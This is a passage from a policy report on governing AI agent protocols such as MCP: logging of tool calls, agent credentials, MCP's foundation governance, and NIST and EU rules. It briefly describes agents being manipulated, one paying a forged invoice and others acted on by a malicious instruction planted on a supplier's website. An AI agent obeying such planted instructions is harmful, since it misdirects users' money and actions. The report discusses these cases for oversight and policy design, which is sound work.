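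A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The protocol's maintainers decide which fields a message must contain and what the official kits do by default, so they are best placed to fix weaknesses that every server inherits. Only the host's developer can ensure that a person really saw and approved a payment. A law that made only one of them responsible would leave the other with little reason to improve.

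### Privacy, cost and actions outside the interface

A log detailed enough to explain the lamp shop's payment would contain the employee's instruction, her email and the shop's bank details. A law could avoid creating another target like the wiretap records by leaving the logs with the companies and requiring them to hand over specific records when an investigator has legal authority. The companies could also deposit hashes of their logs with an outside party every day, which would expose any later alteration while revealing almost nothing about the contents.

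Agent identifiers create a privacy risk. If an assistant used the same identifier everywhere, online shops could combine their records to track its user from one shop to another. The assistant's maker could instead give it a different identifier for each service and keep the list that connects them. This would protect the user from tracking by the shops but not by the maker.

Storing records of agents' tool calls costs little. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a month and the host keeps 400 kilobytes of text for each, including everything the model read. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte, storing the resulting 400 gigabytes would cost about $8 a month. Having a language model check every call would cost $1,000 a month, at the tenth of a cent per call assumed in the comparison with container inspections. Staff to investigate the alarms and keep the logs secure would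 probably cost much more. A large company can afford this, but a volunteer who publishes a free calendar tool cannot, so it would make sense to apply the strictest rules only to payments, deletions and other actions that could do serious damage.

Better messages also don't record actions that never pass through the interface. Agents can operate screens, run code and call private interfaces without producing any MCP or A2A message. Richer records raise only the last of the three shares in the coverage formula.

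Rules for hosts and banks avoid much of this problem. A host can log a click or a typed command as easily as a tool call, because the agent's instructions pass through it either way. Banks record payments however they are made, but many harmful actions don't pass through an institution that would record them. If an agent deletes a customer's files or sends a false message to a stranger by operating a screen, the host's log may be the only record that an agent did it.

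## Who controls the standards and what governments have done

A regulator that wanted a record of every human approval could try persuading the people who write the MCP specification to add a required field for it, or ordering the companies that run agents to keep the record themselves. The first depends on who controls the protocol, and the second on what the law requires.

### Two lead maintainers and eight companies

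Two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over MCP. Bucknall and colleagues, who examined the project's governance documents, say that the post is a lifetime appointment reserved for founders and that someone else can take it over only when a lead maintainer leaves. Six core maintainers decide the protocol's technical direction. Anyone can propose a technical change, but only the lead maintainers can propose a change to the project's own rules.

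Open-source projects often have a leader for life, but some have a way to remove one. In PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, a supermajority of the core maintainers can remove the leader. Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. MCP has no procedure for removing a leader.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted MCP since December 2025, left this arrangement in place. The foundation's board controls its budget and reviews new projects. Each of the eight platinum members (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) appoints one director, and the gold members share one more. Only platinum members have seats on the technical committee. The charter limits the foundation to eight platinum members. The same eight companies have held those places since the launch, and the foundation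 lists the tier as "Not Available".

A company therefore cannot simply pay for more influence. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members, including Huawei, American Express and JPMorgan Chase. At the foundation's published prices, these 18 together pay $3.6 million to $4 million and share one seat, while the eight platinum members together pay $2.8 million to $3 million and have eight seats.

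Bucknall and colleagues compared this structure with two other funds at the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Neither limits the number of platinum members, and both give silver members seats on the board. The Agentic AI Foundation also has an unusual three-year "startup period", during which a platinum member that contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects or a higher limit on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues say that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto. If the period began with the launch, it will end in December 2028.

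One of MCP's lead maintainers also chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight platinum companies. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the leaders could favour their employers' products or reject a security measure their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this position. The foundation's charter has no policy on such conflicts of interest.

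The Agentic AI Foundation records its technical committee's fortnightly meetings and lets anyone watch. Its working groups on traceability and on "governance, risk and regulatory alignment" would be the obvious places to propose a common log format. But a platinum member chairs each group, and the groups can only make proposals to the board and the committee.

Unhappy contributors are free to copy the specification and develop it separately. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival version could compete, because most companies that might back it already support MCP. But large companies can still organise elsewhere. On 7 December 2026, Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Notion announced an alliance to develop standards for sharing customers' information across agents (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable*, 2026).

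The alliance promised to support existing standards, so it looks more like an addition to MCP than a challenge to it. Under its open letter, companies may keep users' conversation history and memories within one platform to protect privacy, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、微软、OpenAI组建AI智能体联盟，推动跨平台数据互通* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those are probably the data that make it hardest for a user to switch assistants.

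### Comparison with the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members, so anyone can join a working group and comment on a draft. A working group's chair decides when the group has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking people to hum.

The IETF's way of choosing leaders differs most from MCP's. Each year, the IETF randomly picks ten people from a pool of active contributors, who can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings. These ten appoint the leaders of its main technical and administrative bodies, usually for two years. If twenty eligible contributors petition to remove a leader, a second randomly chosen committee decides by a three-quarters majority.

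The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Everyone officially participates as an individual, but companies pay employees to take part full-time. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the drafts between 2010 and 2019. Other critics say that the IETF's confrontational style drives away non-profit organisations. Governments have no formal role in the IETF, and a regulator would not gain one by preferring its model.

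The best argument for MCP's structure is that a small group can put security first without waiting for thousands of people to agree. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated authority might be useful or even necessary for this. MCP's leaders removed sessions and tightened the authorisation rules within two years of the protocol's release. But the same authority let them decline the proposed change to how the official kits start local servers, and nobody outside the project could appeal.

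Changing the specification quickly also does little to speed up adoption, because the leaders still have to wait for everyone who runs a server to update. The July revision, for example, was adopted slowly.

An open standards body can also refuse a government. In 2000 the IETF decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards, partly because such features would make the protocols more complex and less secure. The companies behind MCP would find it harder to refuse, since all eight platinum members are based in the United States and sell to regulated customers. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the American government has jurisdiction over this hub, but it has not yet shown that it has an institution willing to use that power.

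### What American agencies have published

The main American programme relies on voluntary cooperation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives a reason close to the trigger claim. It warns that if people cannot trust agents or connect them to other systems, the result may be "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". NIST did not estimate the size of this effect.

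NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts: helping industry write standards and promoting American leadership in international bodies; supporting open protocols; and researching agents' security and identity. NIST will produce voluntary guidelines, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source software, including agent protocols. This funding gives the government some influence over MCP, but no authority over it.

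NIST began by publishing its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) described the answers in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Respondents widely agreed that security concerns were slowing the adoption of agents. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information and support for standards. People who answer a request about security probably care about it more than most, so their agreement is only weak evidence that security is the main barrier.

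A second consultation, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked what support companies were seeing for MCP and how they might identify agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

In one response, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, wrote that many people let agents sign in with a human's credentials. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on logs, because every audit log then shows the human, and investigators cannot tell whether the person or the agent acted. If the lamp shop's employee had given her assistant her bank password, the bank's record would show that she had paid the forged invoice herself.

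In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* agreed that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. Companies can do much of this with existing standards, but a shop or a bank has little control over the agents its customers bring. NIST also warned about consent fatigue: people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A log could then show an approval for every payment even though nobody had considered any of them. The next post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

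The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, including monitoring agents, retaining evidence after an incident and notifying the government. It says the practices may also suit companies that deploy these agents.

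The guidance also defines an incident narrowly, as a significant action that breaks an operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. The lamp shop's payment would not count, because the employee asked for it and a forger supplied the account number, so a reporting scheme that used this definition would miss ordinary fraud.

### Work at the ITU, in China and at ISO

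The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has begun developing standards for AI agents, as has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Bucknall and colleagues also mention a joint ISO committee whose broader work on AI applies to agents.

Governments have formal seats at the ITU, which makes it attractive to countries with little say over MCP. A formal standard would still have to compete with protocols that developers already use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that faster industry projects may overtake a traditional standards process, as TCP/IP overtook OSI.

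Huawei and Lenovo are gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Huawei and Tencent have been building on A2A, so Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep the common protocols. But they share one seat on the foundation's board with many others and have none on its technical committee. If the American government began to use its influence over MCP, China would have a much stronger case for a separate standard.

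### Laws that already reach some tool calls

*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a patchwork of rules. The European Union had a binding law based on risk, Britain relied on existing regulators, and the United States had state laws and non-binding federal guidance. The paper's example of a state law, from Colorado, gives companies a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This duty concerns the outcome of a decision, so it gives companies a reason to keep good records but does not set a format for agents' messages.

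The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their working life. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what it is used for, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan.

Legislators passed the Act in 2024, before MCP existed, and its logging duty does not mention tool calls. The duty would probably still cover them when an agent does high-risk work. If an agent rejects a job applicant after calling a tool that scores CVs, it would be hard to explain the decision from a log that omits that call. The duty would probably not apply to the lamp shop's assistant, which books parcels and pays invoices.

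The Act also requires a company that supplies a tool for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts tools that are available to the public under a free and open-source licence, as many public MCP servers are.

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, are writing standards that will fill in some of the Act's detail, including one on logging. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. This lets European regulators specify what a useful log contains without choosing a protocol. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the delay was one reason for postponing the duties.

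Rules that are not mainly about AI may matter as much. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in Europe, which probably includes a commercial MCP server that customers install. The act requires products to be able to record security-related activity, such as access to data. American health privacy rules already require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient records, whether a nurse or an agent opens the record.

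| Rule | Whom it binds | When it reaches a tool call | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Probably when an agent does high-risk work | 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under a provisional agreement of May 2026 (originally August 2026 and August 2027) |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software sold in the EU | Probably when a commercial server handles the call | 11 December 2027 for the main duties |
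| US health privacy rules | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | When the call touches electronic patient records | In force since 2005 |
| US guidance on incidents | Nobody; it is voluntary | When a company chooses to keep the call as evidence | Published October 2026 |

None of these rules mentions MCP, A2A or a registry. Whether they apply to a company depends on the work its agent does or the data it handles, so a company cannot avoid them by having its agent use a browser instead of MCP. Their weakness is that they may not cover an agent that spends a small firm's money or sends messages to strangers.

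### Leaving standards to industry

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan argues for government restraint because companies will build most of the necessary systems to meet customer demand. People are more likely to use an agent if they can limit its spending, preview its actions and undo its mistakes. Websites want to tell useful agents from malicious ones. For now, Chan wants governments to let agents verify official IDs and to monitor whether private systems are secure, treat all agents fairly and work together.

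MCP's early spread supports this argument, since OpenAI adopted a competitor's protocol without being ordered to. But Chan acknowledges that companies have less reason to build safeguards against failures that affect many businesses at once, because customers rarely choose a product for making the whole system more stable. For example, if many businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could affect all of them. In finance, Chan notes, regulators standardised emergency trading halts only after the 1987 crash.

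Waiting also makes the protocol harder to change, because the difficulty grows with each new server. Bucknall and colleagues expect that adding security to agent protocols will be at least as hard as adding it to the internet was.

A government could use monitoring to judge when to stop waiting, but only if it decides in advance what to look for. For example, it might track how many investigations fail because nobody can establish whether a person or an agent made a payment, which public tool counts like Stein's cannot measure.

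### Government purchasing

A government can set conditions for the agents it buys without regulating anyone else's. Faveri and colleagues recommend open standards written by bodies such as ISO, with government purchasing or tax benefits to encourage their use. They do not believe market forces will be enough, because established companies prefer to protect closed systems. An agency could require that any agent it buys has its own identity, records its actions and exports the log in a common format. Suppliers might then offer the same features to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs money.

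Governments tried to favour OSI through their purchasing and failed, which shows the risk of favouring a standard before products that use it work together. A purchasing rule for agents should therefore require only features that several suppliers have already demonstrated.

Purchasing rules also tend to favour large suppliers. If proving conformance costs $200,000, a company that sells $100 million worth of agents to the government would spend 0.2% of that revenue on it, while a start-up seeking a $500,000 contract would spend 40%. Free testing tools would reduce the problem. Purchasing rules would still not affect companies that never sell to the government, which probably include the worst offenders.

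### A logging duty for any protocol

A law could require whoever runs an agent to record certain actions, such as payments and deletions, however the agent carries them out. Unlike a rule tied to MCP, such a law would still apply if the protocol changed, and it would cover actions that bypass MCP. The AI Act already works this way for high-risk systems and offers a model for extending the requirement to other consequential actions.

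Surveillance is the most serious objection. If the law let officials search hosts' logs freely, they would learn far more than they could from payment records. Legislators could limit how long companies keep the logs and require a court order for access, but a future government could weaken both rules.

A duty to keep logs would achieve little if agents used people's credentials, because the logs would attribute the agents' actions to those people. Legislators would therefore also have to require separate credentials for agents. A company that controls its own login system can issue these, but consumers will go on sharing their passwords unless banks and shops offer an easy way to authorise an agent.

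### Certifying registries or servers

There are far fewer registries than servers, so certifying registries would take less work than certifying each server. A certified registry might have to verify each publisher's identity, scan new versions and remove dangerous servers promptly. Assistants could then warn users about servers from outside certified registries, as browsers warn about unencrypted pages. Companies could choose tools more confidently, and a regulator would know whom to contact about a faulty one.

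Such a rule would give registries considerable power over who can offer tools. A registry owned by an AI company could approve the company's own tools faster or impose harder tests on a rival's. Chan suggests watching for this kind of favouritism in agent infrastructure, although he had seen no evidence of it. Several independent registries would reduce the danger, but developers might then choose the most lenient one, as merchants could with payment card scanners.

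Certifying individual servers would raise costs most for small developers. If a manual assessment cost $5,000 and covered only one version, a developer who released 15 versions would pay $75,000. A payment company could afford that, but a volunteer would stop updating the server or stop offering it. Delaying updates would make some servers less secure. Automated scans could be nearly free, but they can check only what is visible in the code or messages. Regulators could reserve manual assessments for servers that move money or handle medical records.

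### Mandating one protocol

A single mandatory protocol would give investigators one format for all the messages it covers. It would also end the uncertainty that makes companies wait for one another, and it could force reluctant companies to open their systems, as Britain's open banking order forced banks to do.

That order worked because the regulator could name nine banks and define a narrow set of actions. Agents do far more varied work and can do much of it without MCP. A mandate that did not cover browsers and terminals would miss the work agents do through them, while banning agents from using them would outlaw many useful agents.

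Writing MCP into law could lock in requirements that soon become outdated. A law written in June 2026 that required servers to log MCP session numbers would have been obsolete by the end of July, when the new version removed sessions. If legislators instead required servers to follow the latest version, the decisions of MCP's two lead maintainers, whom neither voters nor contributors can dismiss, would have the force of law.

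A mandate could also divide the world's agents into national groups. If the United States required MCP and China required a standard of its own, a company operating in both countries would have to support two. Language models could write much of the translation between the formats, so the direct cost might be modest. Investigators would have more difficulty, because the records of a task that crossed the border would be split between two systems under two governments. Faveri and colleagues would prefer countries to refer to shared international standards in their own laws, so that they can differ on policy and still keep their technology compatible.

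### What a government could change later

Acting too early is much riskier for some of these choices than for others. An agency can drop a purchasing condition when the next contract comes up, and a regulator can revise the list of actions that companies must log. A mandated protocol is much harder to withdraw, because every company that built its systems around it would have to pay to change them. A mandate should therefore require much stronger evidence than a limited logging duty.

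Delay does the most harm when it comes to identifying agents. A company that starts logging in 2028 can keep good records from then on, but it cannot determine whether an employee or an agent made an earlier payment if the agent used the employee's password. Giving agents their own credentials also helps whichever protocol becomes the standard, and a bank can do this without waiting for MCP's maintainers to agree.
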